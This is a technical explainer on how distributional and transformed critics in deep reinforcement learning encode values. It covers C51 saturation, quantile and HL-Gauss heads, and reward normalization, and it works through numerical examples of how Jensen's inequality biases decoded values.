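The atoms are z_i = V_min + iΔ, with spacing Δ = (V_max − V_min)/(N − 1). For Atari, Bellemare and colleagues chose 51 atoms from −10 to 10, which are 0.4 apart, after preliminary tests on five games. When the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new state, it takes the critic's probabilities p_j for the best action there and builds a target in three steps:

1. It shrinks every atom by γ and shifts it by the reward, so z_j moves to r + γz_j and keeps its probability.
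2. It clips the moved atoms to the range from V_min to V_max.
3. It projects them back onto the fixed atoms by dividing each probability between the two nearest ones, as in two-hot encoding. With r = 3 and γ = 0.8, the atom at 4.0 moves to 6.2, and the atoms at 6.0 and 6.4 each get half its probability.

Together, the steps give atom i the target probability

m_i = Σ_j [1 − |clip(r + γz_j) − z_i|/Δ] p_j,

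where the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. A cross-entropy loss then moves the predicted probabilities towards m. (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, print the two projection weights the wrong way round, in their formulas for both two-hot encoding and C51. With their version, a target of 6.148 would decode to 6.252.)

The projection splits each moved atom's probability between the two nearest fixed atoms, with weights that make their average position equal to the moved atom's. This preserves the mean, so C51's readout satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation unless clipping changes the value.

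### What saturation does to the values

C51 was trained on Atari rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Farebrother and colleagues combined this support with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. At that discount factor, clipped rewards allow values of up to 100, ten times V_max. An agent that collects more than one point of clipped reward per ten decisions has an offset above 10.

In the three-state loop, the step from A to B gives a reward of 3. If γ = 0.99 and the agent clips every target at 10, the estimates rise until V(A) reaches 10. From then on, V(C) = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and V(B) = 0.99 × 9.9 = 9.801. The next target for A is 3 + 0.99 × 9.801 = 12.703, which the agent clips to 10.

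| γ | True V(A) | True V(B) | True gap | Clipped V(A) | Clipped V(B) | Clipped gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.148 | 3.934 | 2.213 | 6.148 | 3.934 | 2.213 |
| 0.99 | 101.007 | 98.997 | 2.010 | 10 | 9.801 | 0.199 |
| 0.999 | 1,001.001 | 999.000 | 2.001 | 10 | 9.980 | 0.020 |

At γ = 0.99, the clipped V(A) is a tenth of its true value, and so is the gap between A and B. The clipped values still look right because they are in the right order, training has converged, and 10 is a believable number of points.

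No inverse transform can recover the true values, because the critic settles on the same three values for any reward of 0.3 or more on the step from A to B. The true value of A is 10.1 if that reward is 0.3, and about 101,000 if it is 3,000. The clipped values encode the number of steps until the next reward that reaches the ceiling, which is zero for A, one for C and two for B.

The values preserve the order of the states only because the loop is so simple. If every reward were one point higher, all three values would be exactly 10. They would also be 10 with the original rewards if the agent summed three observed rewards before bootstrapping, because every target would then include the reward of 3. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) describes a critic that combines such multi-step targets with a clipped support.

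Saturation can also make the agent choose the wrong action. Suppose the agent could take a shortcut from C straight back to B for a reward of 1. Repeating the shortcut earns a reward of 1 every two steps, while the full loop earns 3 every three steps. At γ = 0.99, the true values in C are 99.007 for the shortcut and 99.997 for going on to A. The clipped critic gives 10 for the shortcut and 9.9 for going on to A, so the agent would take the shortcut and halve its average reward per step.

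Despite this, C51's mean score on Atari was 701 per cent of human level and its median was 178 per cent, compared with 228 and 79 per cent for DQN. It beat DQN in 50 of 57 games. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that the support makes all returns above V_max equivalent, and they were surprised that similar clipping of DQN's values hurt performance in most games. C51 may have succeeded because getting the next reward soon, like maximizing the number of rewards, is a decent strategy in many Atari games.

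### Signs of saturation

The most direct sign is probability on an end atom. In the loop at γ = 0.99, a C51 critic puts all of A's probability, 75 per cent of C's and 56 per cent of B's on the top atom. At γ = 0.8, it puts almost none there.

The readout alone is a poor test of whether returns exceed the support. Suppose a state leads to a return of 100 with a probability of 5 per cent and to 0 otherwise. Its true value is 5, which is inside a support that ends at 10. C51 moves the 100 to the top atom and reads out 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This readout is far from the limit, but the 5 per cent probability on the top atom reveals the clipping.

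Another sign of saturation is that retraining the critic with a higher γ or larger rewards barely changes its values. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 should multiply the offset by ten, and doubling the rewards should double it.

During training, the agent can also record how much the clipping removes. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) calls the difference between the decoded target and the true target the truncation bias. For A in the saturated loop, it is 10 − 12.703 = −2.703. The error in the value is much larger because each lap around the loop passes the error on, giving −2.703/(1 − γ³) = −91.007. With a long horizon, a small truncation bias can therefore produce a very large error in the value.

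### Quantile heads

C51 fixes the returns and learns their probabilities, while a quantile head fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) proposed one such head, QR-DQN, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. For each action, the network outputs estimates of several quantiles of the return. The 90 per cent quantile, for example, is the value that the return stays below nine times out of ten. The readout is the average of these estimates.

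For a quantile τ with current estimate q and target y, the basic loss is τ(y − q) if the target is above the estimate and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. At τ = 0.9, the gradient from a target above the estimate is nine times as large as from one below it, so the estimate settles where one target in ten is above it. If a return is 0 or 8 with equal probability, four evenly spaced quantiles settle at 0, 0, 8 and 8, and their average is 4. For state A of the loop at γ = 0.99, every quantile settles at 101.007.

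A quantile head's outputs can be any number, so there is no range to choose and the outputs can't saturate. The values are in raw reward units unless the agent clips its rewards or normalizes its targets, which changes the units as it would for any other critic. A later version, the implicit quantile network (IQN), takes the quantile level τ as an extra input, so it can estimate any quantile. Its value estimate is an average over randomly drawn values of τ, so it varies slightly between evaluations.

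Dabney and colleagues report that QR-DQN significantly outperformed C51 on Atari. According to *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), later work turned to quantiles because C51 often needs a new support when reward sizes change. However, Chang and colleagues note that extreme quantiles are hard to estimate and that quantile estimates can cross, for instance when the estimate for the 80 per cent quantile exceeds the one for the 90 per cent quantile. The outputs then no longer describe a valid distribution, although their average can still be a good value estimate.

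Categorical critics are still used. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as widely adopted, and *XQCfD* (2026) trains its critic with C51's update, including the clipping.

### What a critic's histogram means

The targets a categorical critic learned from determine whether its output can be read as a forecast. If it can, two peaks mean two possible outcomes, and a wide histogram means a risky situation.

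In an undiscounted episode, a step with no reward might be followed by a final coin flip for 0 or 8 points. C51 passes the whole distribution, half at 0 and half at 8, back to the earlier state. A two-hot critic that bootstraps after one step passes back only the average, 4. HL-Gauss, a loss that Ehsan Imani and Martha White introduced for ordinary regression in 2018, also starts from a single number but spreads it over several bins in the shape of a bell curve.

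| Critic | Just before the flip | One step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | Half on 0, half on 8 | Half on 0, half on 8 |
| Two-hot | Half on 0, half on 8 | All on 4 |
| HL-Gauss | A bump at 0 and a bump at 8 | One bump at 4 |

All three critics give both states a value of 4, but one step before the flip only C51 still shows that the outcome will be 0 or 8. The other two histograms show how the *targets* vary. They include the randomness of the rewards the agent observed before it bootstrapped and any changes in the critic's own estimates during training, but not the randomness that comes later. Using more steps of observed rewards, such as MuZero's ten, includes more of that later randomness. If a critic is trained on complete returns, its histogram includes all of it and so describes the distribution of returns, even with two-hot targets.

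The width of an HL-Gauss target distribution is largely a design choice. Each bin's weight is the area within it under a normal curve centred on the target y, divided by the curve's total area inside the support. Farebrother and colleagues set the standard deviation σ to 0.75 bin widths, which spreads a target over about six bins. With 51 bins from −10 to 10, σ is 0.29 points for every state, regardless of how uncertain the return is.

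The bell curve also causes errors near the ends of the support. Chang and colleagues call the part of the curve outside the support the leaked mass. For a target of 10, the top of the support, half the curve leaks, and the rest decodes to about 9.73. A target of 12.7 is so far outside the support that the area of the curve inside it rounds to zero, and the code printed in *Stop Regressing* would divide zero by zero unless something clips the target first.

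Describing risk or several possible outcomes requires a critic that learns the distribution of returns. Bellemare and colleagues give an example from Space Invaders, in which three of the available actions fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. C51, their distributional agent, assigned substantial probability to a return of 0 for these actions but not for the safe ones. In Pong, its predicted distribution had two peaks over five consecutive frames because the exact timing of a reward depends on parts of the game's memory that the agent can't observe.

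C51's histogram describes randomness in the game and in the agent's behaviour, not uncertainty about the estimate itself, so it can be narrow even when that uncertainty is large. Projection onto the atoms also widens it artificially. In the loop at γ = 0.8, the return from A is certain, but C51 gives it a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, because each projection splits probability between neighbouring atoms and the spread accumulates from state to state. Repeated projection can add up to Δ/(2√(1−γ²)) to the standard deviation, which for atoms 0.4 apart is 0.33 at γ = 0.8 and 1.42 at γ = 0.99. Bellemare and colleagues noticed the effect on Atari, where the distributions often looked like bell curves although the games are deterministic.

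### Why classification helps

If HL-Gauss doesn't model the distribution of returns, comparing it with C51 can test what made C51 work. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on 60 Atari games with four losses (squared error, two-hot, C51 and HL-Gauss), using five runs of 200 million frames per game. HL-Gauss did best, ahead of C51. It beat squared error in about three quarters of the games, and by at least 10 per cent in half of them. Two-hot did worse than squared error, consistent with the poor results of two-hot critics in PPO.

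The gains over squared error were often larger with bigger networks and other tasks:

| Setting | Gain of HL-Gauss over squared error |
|---|---|
| Atari, one game at a time, mixture-of-experts network | About 30 per cent |
| Atari, many games or variants at once | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a transformer | 40 per cent |
| Simulated robot grasping, with a transformer | 67 per cent higher peak performance |

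HL-Gauss beat the best earlier result, which used C51, by about 45 per cent when one network learned 40 Atari games from recorded play. This comparison used only one training run per configuration.

A control experiment partly explains the advantage. The researchers kept the bins and the softmax but trained the readout with a squared error, and the advantage disappeared. That critic had the same limited range as the others, so neither the bins nor the ceiling on the values explains it. The advantage depends on the cross-entropy loss, and modelling the distribution seems to matter less.

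The advantage also depends on the problem. It mostly vanished when the critic evaluated the fixed policy that had collected the data, which suggests that classification helps critics keep up with moving targets. HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well when the researchers removed the random action repeats that they normally add to Atari. (The caption of the relevant figure states the opposite, but the text and the paper's conclusion about noise both support this reading.)

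Farebrother and colleagues also used linear probes to compare what the networks had learned. They froze each trained network up to its second-to-last layer and trained a new linear layer on top to play the game. Features from the cross-entropy critics led to better play than those from squared-error critics, and HL-Gauss features were the best. The probe measures how useful the features are for learning a policy. It doesn't test whether the original critic's values can be read from them in game points.

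Later results are more mixed. Chang and colleagues added HL-Gauss to TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous control, and tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks with ten runs each. On two of them, turning a small object with a finger and making a one-legged robot stand, it matched squared error or did worse. *Start Classifying* (2026) applies HL-Gauss critics to the training of language models, again with a fixed range of values.

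### Fitting returns into a small support

A designer who doesn't know the range of returns can rescale the rewards until the returns fit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) do this for SimbaV2, a network architecture for robot control, in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its critic has 101 atoms from −5 to 5. Like PPO's reward scaling, the method keeps a running discounted sum G of past rewards, but it divides each reward by

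max(√(variance of G + ε), G_max/5),

where ε is a tiny constant and G_max is the largest G so far. The standard deviation brings returns to a similar spread in every task, and the other term is there to keep them inside the support.

In the loop, G_max equals the true value of A, and the second term decides. Leaving aside the entropy bonus that SimbaV2's critic also learns, a perfect critic would emit these values:

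| γ | Divisor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 5 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.99 | 20.20 | 5 | 4.90 | 4.95 |

At γ = 0.99, SimbaV2's outputs are exactly half those of the saturated C51 critic, which were 10, 9.80 and 9.90. The outputs alone don't show which critic has lost information. Multiplying SimbaV2's outputs by 20.20 gives the true values, but there is no way to recover them from the C51 critic. Probability on the top atom is therefore a warning sign of lost information but doesn't prove it, because SimbaV2 is designed to put the best returns there.

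Scaling returns to fit the support reduces resolution. SimbaV2's atoms are 0.1 apart, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to 2.02 points, about the difference between A and B. The divisor also changes whenever the agent sets a new record, so the critic must relearn its values, as in PPO.

Without the G_max term, the scaling would be the same as PPO's, and A would need an output of 123 at γ = 0.99, far outside the support. Lee and colleagues saw this failure in easy tasks such as balancing a pole. Once the agent succeeded every time, the returns hardly varied, so the scaling magnified them beyond the support and the training signal collapsed. Over all 57 tasks, the average score fell from 0.892 to 0.868 without the G_max bound, to 0.852 without reward scaling, and to 0.846 with a squared error instead of the categorical loss. With three runs per variant, the confidence intervals overlap.

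The printed formula for G needs correcting before anyone uses it to decode a critic. It multiplies the old sum by 1 − γ, when it should multiply by γ. With 1 − γ, G in the loop would never exceed about 3, the divisor would be 1.41 and the value of A would be 72, so the scaling would not work as intended. The printed formula also records only the largest G, not the largest absolute value, so it doesn't bound large negative returns.

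Chang and colleagues' method, DySEL, adapts the support to the returns by learning V_min and V_max along with the critic. A penalty on the size of the support keeps the bins narrow, and a limit on the probability mass that leaks outside the support keeps it wide enough. Both are necessary. Without the size penalty, the support grew indefinitely, because the cross-entropy is zero when all the critic's targets fall into one huge bin. DySEL matched HL-Gauss with a fixed range of −100 to 100 on most tasks and clearly beat it on some humanoid tasks. In several tasks the support kept growing throughout training, so the same probabilities represent different values at different checkpoints, and anyone interpreting them needs the V_min and V_max saved with each checkpoint.

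### Returns normalized per task

When one critic learns many tasks, each task can have its own divisor. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, train critics of up to a billion parameters this way. Their method, BRC, shares one categorical critic between tasks and feeds it a learned code for the task. For each task it stores Ḡ, the largest absolute return that the agent has seen from any state, and rescales rewards to

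r · V_max/(Ḡ + λ), with λ = αH/(1−γ).

The term λ accounts for the entropy bonus, which averages αH per step and adds up to λ over the effective horizon. Here H is the policy's entropy and α is the weight of the bonus.

A BRC value is therefore roughly a fraction of the best return seen in that task. If λ is negligible, state A of the loop gets V_max at every discount factor, even if all rewards are made a thousand times larger. To convert a value to reward units, an interpreter multiplies it by (Ḡ + λ)/V_max for that task and checkpoint. The result still includes the entropy bonus. Unlike PopArt, BRC subtracts nothing, so zero and the sign of a value keep their meaning.

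Because Ḡ never falls, one episode with an unusually high return can permanently shrink a task's values. If that return is ten times the usual one, ordinary returns then occupy only a tenth of the range. Ḡ can also include the critic's errors, since the agent uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return when a time limit cuts an episode short.

Nauman and colleagues compared losses on nine humanoid tasks. Normalizing the returns only partly reduced the imbalance between tasks, and adding a cross-entropy loss reduced it further. About 60 per cent of the improvement over their baseline came from the larger network architecture.

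The robotics company Physical Intelligence normalizes by time instead. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The policy's critic is a separate network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs probabilities for 201 bins. It predicts the negative of the number of steps left until the task succeeds, divided by the task's maximum length, so values lie between −1 and 0, where 0 means success.

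A value of −0.25 means 500 more steps in a task with a maximum of 2,000 steps, but only 100 in a task with a maximum of 400. If the bins are evenly spaced, each covers about 10 steps in the longer task and 2 in the shorter one. Because the returns are undiscounted sums over finite episodes, the maximum length takes the place of the effective horizon, and an interpreter needs to know it for every task.

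The critic learns from complete returns, without bootstrapping, so two peaks in its histogram can be read as two possible outcomes. But these outcomes reflect the behavior that produced the data, which comes at first from human demonstrators and later from a mixture of demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The histogram therefore doesn't necessarily describe what the current policy would achieve.

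## Why inverting the transform may not return the expected value

In the three-state loop, the return from each state is deterministic, so applying h⁻¹ or symexp to a perfect critic's output gives the exact raw value. In most tasks, the return from a state varies, so the decoded output of a perfectly trained critic can be well below the expected return, by an amount that depends on the discount factor.

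### Jensen's inequality

Training with a squared error moves a critic's output towards the average of its targets. If the targets are returns compressed by a function h, the critic learns the average of h(G), where G is the return. Applying the inverse of h to that average gives the expected return only if the average of h(G) equals h applied to the average of G.

Inverting the average transformed return gives the expected return if the transform is linear, as in PopArt and plain reward scaling, but generally not if it is curved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a number that is 0 or 2 with equal chance. Its average is 1, and the square of 1 is 1, but the average of the two squares, 0 and 4, is 2. Squaring is a convex function, meaning its slope increases as its input grows. Jensen's inequality states that the average output of a convex function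 is never below its output for the average input. For a concave function, whose slope decreases, the inequality is reversed. Both h and symlog are concave for positive returns, so averaging the compressed returns and inverting the result underestimates the expected return.

Suppose the return from a state is 0 or 200 with equal chance, so the expected return is 100. With ε = 0.001, a perfect critic gives these results:

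| Scale on which the critic averages | 0 becomes | 200 becomes | Average | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-transform | 0 | 13.38 | 6.69 | 57.2 |
| symlog | 0 | 5.30 | 2.65 | 13.2 |
| Raw units | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The first row applies to R2D2 and MuZero, the second to TD-MPC2 and the 2023 version of DreamerV3, and the third to the 2025 version. The 2025 critic would put 50 per cent of the probability on the bin at 0, 17 per cent on the bin at 179.7 and 33 per cent on the bin at 210.5, for an expected value of 100.

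For losses, the error changes sign and the decoded value is too high. A return that is equally likely to be 0 or −200 has a mean of −100 but decodes under h to −57.2. If a state can lead to both gains and losses, the error can go either way. For example, a return that is −10 with 90 per cent probability and 90 otherwise has a mean of 0 but decodes to about −4.

### The size of the gap

Let g be the transform, and let the return have mean μ and variance σ². If the returns stay fairly close to μ, a second-order expansion of g around μ gives

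E[g(G)] ≈ g(μ) + ½g″(μ)σ².

The first-order term drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. When the readout inverts g, a small error in the compressed value turns into that error divided by the slope g′(μ). Hence

decoded value − μ ≈ σ²g″(μ)/(2g′(μ)).

For the square root, g(x) = √(x+1) − 1, the ratio g″/g′ is −1/(2(x+1)). For symlog it is −1/(x+1). The gaps for positive returns are therefore

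square root: −σ²/(4(μ+1))

symlog: −σ²/(2(μ+1)).

If the return is either 90 or 110, the formulas give gaps of −0.248 and −0.495, and the exact gaps are −0.248 and −0.496. If the return is either 0 or 200, the formulas give −25 and −50, but the exact gaps are −43 and −87, because the two returns are too far apart for a second-order expansion to be accurate. The linear term in h makes its gap smaller than that of the pure square root. With ε = 0.001, the reduction is 2 per cent at a mean of 100 and 50 per cent at a mean of about 250,000.

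*Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026) derives the same kind of bias for the logarithm of an average of N noisy measurements. The bias is about −s²/(2Nμ²) in logarithmic units, where μ and s² are the mean and variance of one measurement, so averaging before taking the logarithm divides the bias by about N. In the example, averaging returns in pairs before applying symlog would raise the decoded value from 13.2 to 36.8.

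### How the gap changes with the discount factor

Both σ² and μ depend on γ, and how their ratio behaves depends on where the randomness comes from.

If each reward has independent noise with variance v, the variance of the return is v/(1−γ²), because the noise k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k and its variance by γ^{2k}. The mean is about r̄/(1−γ), so for large returns the square-root gap is about −v/(4r̄(1+γ)). As γ approaches 1, this gap approaches −v/(8r̄), and the symlog gap approaches twice that. When every reward in the loop has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the square root makes the decoded value of A too low by about 0.10 at γ = 0.8 and 0.12 at γ = 0.99, and symlog makes it too low by about 0.19 and 0.25. B and C have nearly the same error at γ = 0.99, so the states keep their ranking.

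If rewards differ between whole episodes, the gap grows with the horizon. For example, an episode might give a reward of 2 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability, and the agent might learn which only after the first step. The standard deviation and mean of the return are then both proportional to 1/(1−γ), and so is σ²/μ.

| γ | Possible returns | Expected return | Decoded from h | Decoded from symlog |
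|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 or 10 | 5 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 or 20 | 10 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0 or 200 | 100 | 57.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.999 | 0 or 2,000 | 1,000 | 543 | 43.7 |

The expected return rises tenfold between the last two rows, but the value decoded from symlog rises only 3.3-fold. Someone who inverted the outputs of two such critics and compared them would greatly underestimate how fast the offset grows with the horizon. An Atari agent that sometimes loses its last life early and sometimes plays on for thousands of steps is closer to this case than to the one with independent noise.

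### Bootstrapping repeats the penalty

The calculations so far assume that the critic learns from complete returns. A bootstrapping critic instead compresses a target made of observed rewards and a decoded estimate of a later state's value. That estimate is already too low if the rewards after that state are random, and averaging the new targets in compressed units lowers the result again.

In a continuing task with independent reward noise, suppose that each target contains n observed rewards. One backup lowers the decoded value by the variance of those n rewards divided by 4(μ+1). The next estimate inherits γⁿ of the error and adds a fresh penalty, so the penalties sum to

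total gap ≈ −v(1 + γⁿ)/(4r̄(1 + γ)).

For the noisy loop at γ = 0.99, the square-root gap is about 0.25 with one-step targets, 0.24 with ten-step targets, 0.17 with hundred-step targets and 0.12 with complete returns. One-step bootstrapping roughly doubles the gap because it computes the penalty for noise k steps ahead at that later state and then discounts it by γ^k, whereas a complete return weights the same noise by only γ^{2k}. Two critics with the same transform, discount factor and policy can therefore decode to different values because their targets differ in length. In Agent57, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use Retrace, which gives later rewards less weight when the current policy would rarely take the recorded actions, so the effective target length varies from one stored sequence to the next.

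*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) examines a related distinction for an exponential transform, which it uses to make agents avoid or seek risk. Applying the transform once to the whole return gives a different objective from applying it at every step, and the difference vanishes as the curvature goes to zero. The paper bounds the accumulated bias of its own critic by γ/(1−γ) times the largest single-step error, a factor of 99 at γ = 0.99. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) identifies discounting as the reason exponential transforms of the return no longer fit a Bellman equation exactly.

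### A different equation, and a taste for certainty

One can also regard the decoded number as correct under a different definition of value. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) study values that satisfy v(s) = E[f(R, v(s′))] for many functions f. The ordinary Bellman equation is the case f = R + γv, and the transformed one is the case f = h(R + γh⁻¹(v)). In their view, the equation defines the value, so a critic trained with h has no error to correct, but its value is no longer an expected return.

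Such values can be averse to risk. Their example uses a different non-linearity, power discounting, which replaces γv by (v+1)^γ − 1 for positive v. One action leads for certain to a state worth 1. The other leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p, and otherwise ends the episode. Under ordinary discounting the gamble is always worth twice as much. Under power discounting with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the certain action is worth 0.41 and the gamble 0.36, so the agent plays safe. (The text says at one point that the preference reverses for large p, but the formula and the paper's own figure show that it happens for small p.)

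The h-transform has the same effect. A critic trained on h-transformed returns values an even chance of 0 or 200 at 57.2, so it ranks a certain return of 60 higher. With symlog, even a certain 14 would rank above the gamble. For losses the order reverses, and the critic ranks an even chance of 0 or −200 above a certain −60.

Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in Q-learning a concave transform makes the learned values fall short of the Bellman backup, and a convex one makes them exceed it. The gap depends on how random each action's outcome is, so it differs between actions in the same state, and the action with the highest learned value may not be the best one. An interpreter who only wants to know which action the agent prefers can ignore the gap, because the agent acts on the distorted values, but it matters if the interpreter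 treats that preference as evidence about expected reward.

### A measurement of the logarithmic gap

Luo and Li (2026), in *Escaping the One-Step Trap*, prove what a two-hot head in log space learns and check the result against a trained network. Their world models predict the outcome of a whole skill, such as walking to a doorway, in one jump. One head predicts the skill's duration D, using 101 symlog bins and the same readout as TD-MPC2.

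The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the average target weights. Each two-hot target averages to the symlog of its duration, so the whole prediction averages to E[ln(1+D)]. Leaving aside rounding to the bins, the readout is therefore

exp(E[ln(1+D)]) − 1.

This is a shifted geometric mean, found by adding 1 to each duration, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1. It is never larger than the ordinary mean. The proof assumes only that the durations are positive, so it also applies to a critic whose targets are positive returns. For returns of 0 and 200, the formula gives √(1 × 201) − 1 ≈ 13.2, the value in the first table.

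In one test, a skill takes either 4 or 64 steps with equal probability. The mean duration is 34, but the head should return √(5 × 65) − 1 = 17.03. The skill ends in a state worth 1 if it takes 4 steps and a state worth 0 if it takes 64, so its true value at γ = 0.99 is 0.480. Using a duration of 17.03 for both outcomes gives 0.421, and the trained network matched this prediction to within 0.0001.

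The shortfall of 0.059 combines the Jensen gap with a larger error in the opposite direction. Treating duration and outcome as unrelated lowers the value by 0.109, because it ignores that the good outcome also comes sooner. The geometric mean then raises the value by 0.050, because a shorter predicted duration means less discounting. So a bias that lowers a head's output can raise a value the agent computes from it. When Luo and Li also gave the head the state where the skill ended, the duration was no longer random and the network's value was 0.4796, almost exactly right.

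### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to average in raw units, as the 2025 DreamerV3 readout does, but the average is then sensitive to stray probability on the far bins.

If a trained categorical critic averages its bins before inverting the transform, an interpreter can sometimes reverse the order afterwards. In the example, inverting MuZero's bins first and then averaging gives 100.1 instead of 57.2, and the 2023 DreamerV3 bins give 100.3 instead of 13.2. This works only for randomness that the histogram contains. If a critic bootstraps after a few steps, its targets already include the gaps from later steps, and changing the final readout doesn't remove them. R2D2's critic outputs only the average, so an interpreter can't reverse the order there.

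Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, change the training instead. They use a logarithm to even out the action gap (the difference in value between the best and second-best action), not to handle large scores. In a task with one distant reward and a low discount factor, this gap is many orders of magnitude smaller far from the reward than near it, and they argue that a network struggles with the unevenness. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made no significant difference in their test task, and neither did adding 100 to every action value, so they ruled out the absolute and relative sizes of the gaps as the cause. A logarithm turns γ^k, the discount on a reward k steps away, into k ln γ, which makes the gaps about equal at every distance.

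Their mapping is f(x) = c ln(x + γ^k) + d, where k sets roughly how many steps from a reward of 1 the critic can still resolve differences. To avoid the Jensen gap, they split each update in two. Let Q̃ be the head output, V = f⁻¹(Q̃) its decoded value and U the new target in reward units. The agent first moves a little way towards the target in raw units, then compresses the result and moves the head output towards it:

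Û = V + β_reg(U − V)

Q̃ ← Q̃ + β_log(f(Û) − Q̃).

With β_reg = 1, this is the ordinary transformed update. With a small β_reg, Û stays close to V, and the logarithm is almost linear between them. For returns of 0 or 200, a symlog mapping and a small β_log, the decoded value settles at 13.2 with β_reg = 1, at 94.8 with β_reg = 0.1 and at 99.5 with β_reg = 0.01.

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the method converges to the true optimal values if β_reg goes to zero and the product of the two step sizes shrinks at the usual rate. On a chain of 50 states where a quarter of the moves went the wrong way, the error with β_reg = 1 stayed well above zero. Their Atari agent, LogDQN, kept β_reg fixed at 0.1, so part of the error should remain. It also learns positive and negative rewards in separate heads, since a logarithm can't take negative values. An interpreter has to decode each head and subtract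 the negative head's value from the positive head's.

Fatemi and Tavakoli extend the two-step update to a broad class of curved mappings and to any number of reward channels, each with its own mapping. Their convergence theorem requires only that the *product* of the step sizes go to zero, which would let β_reg stay constant. This can't be right as stated, because setting β_reg to 1 and letting the other step size decay satisfies the conditions but reproduces the ordinary transformed update, which the same paper shows to be biased. In the example above, β_reg = 0.1 leaves the value at 94.8 however small the other step size becomes. The bias disappears only if β_reg shrinks too, as the earlier theorem requires.

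Their own agent, LogLinDQN, has a further safeguard. Its mapping is logarithmic up to about 1 and linear above that. Even plain averaging in mapped units would decode the returns of 0 or 200 to about 98.5, because only the short curved section near zero contributes to the error. However, the mapping does not compress large values. The agent was competitive with the better of DQN and LogDQN on many of 55 Atari games, including ones with frequent rewards, where the pure logarithm does badly.

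### How much the gap matters in practice

The gap between the inverted value and the expected return is zero when nothing is random. The Atari games themselves are deterministic, and Pohlen and colleagues got clearly better scores with the h-transform than without it. For playing those games, having targets that a network can fit matters more than avoiding a distortion of the values.

Targets can be random even in a deterministic game. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that randomness in the agent's policy interacts with a non-linear Bellman equation just as randomness in the environment does. Pohlen and colleagues trained their agent on both one-step and ten-step transitions. In a deterministic game, a one-step target is certain, but a ten-step target depends on any exploratory actions the agent took along the way. Many evaluations also add randomness on purpose. For instance, LogDQN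 and LogLinDQN played a version of Atari that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time.

High scores are also weak evidence that decoded values match expected returns, and comparing the two directly can't isolate the Jensen gap, because critics have other errors. TD-MPC2 averages in log space, which should make its values too low when returns are positive, yet Lin and colleagues found them too high. In Q-learning agents such as R2D2, taking the maximum, a convex function, over noisy action values pushes the estimates up, which is also an instance of Jensen's inequality. MuZero has a different bias in random environments. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that its loss pulls together the values of different states that could follow the same earlier state, and may not recover the correct values even with a perfect model. So h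 may be only part of the reason a MuZero critic's decoded value is below the average return.

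## Putting two critics on a common scale

To compare two critics, an interpreter first converts each head output to an expected return in reward units and checks the result against returns that the agent actually earns. The discount factor needs separate treatment because it is part of the definition of the return, so even a perfectly decoded value depends on it.

### From head output to reward units

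An agent transforms the rewards first and the targets afterwards, so an interpreter works backwards:

1. Find the readout in the training code. The best place to look is the line that builds the bootstrapped target, because the agent can add the critic's estimate to the rewards only if both are in the same units. Everything the code does to the head output before that addition belongs to the readout.
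2. Invert the transform, with the constants and bin positions of this particular agent. If the head has bins, average before or after inverting, as the training code does.
3. Restore the saved shift and scale, using the values for the right task and checkpoint.
4. Undo any change to the rewards. Multiply by the divisor if the agent scaled them, and add R̄/(1−γ) if it centered them. If the agent adds an entropy or exploration bonus to its rewards, the value still includes that bonus.
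5. Convert the discount factor to environment steps if the agent repeats its actions.

The order in which the transformations are undone affects the result. Suppose an agent divides its rewards by 10 and then compresses its targets with h, using ε = 0.001. Division turns a raw value of 101 into 10.1, and compression turns that into a head output of 2.342. Inverting h and then multiplying by 10 gives 101 again. Multiplying first and then inverting h gives 568, which is wrong but could easily be mistaken for a real game score.

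New readouts keep appearing. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, train critics for language models on tasks where the reward has known limits. With an ordinary linear output, their critic predicted values outside those limits and training became unstable. They now pass the head output z through an arctangent:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min)(½ + arctan(z)/π).

With rewards between 0 and 1, a head output z of 1 gives a value V of 0.75, and a z of 10 gives only 0.968. The loss compares V, not z, with the observed reward, so the critic averages in reward units and there is no Jensen gap.

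### Agents that repeat their actions

Many agents choose an action and repeat it for several steps, for example four frames in Atari. Schaul and colleagues point out that changing the time resolution of a reward sequence generally changes the scale a critic needs, even if the total reward stays the same. If an agent repeats each action k times and discounts by γ per decision, its discount factor per environment step is

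γ_step = γ^(1/k).

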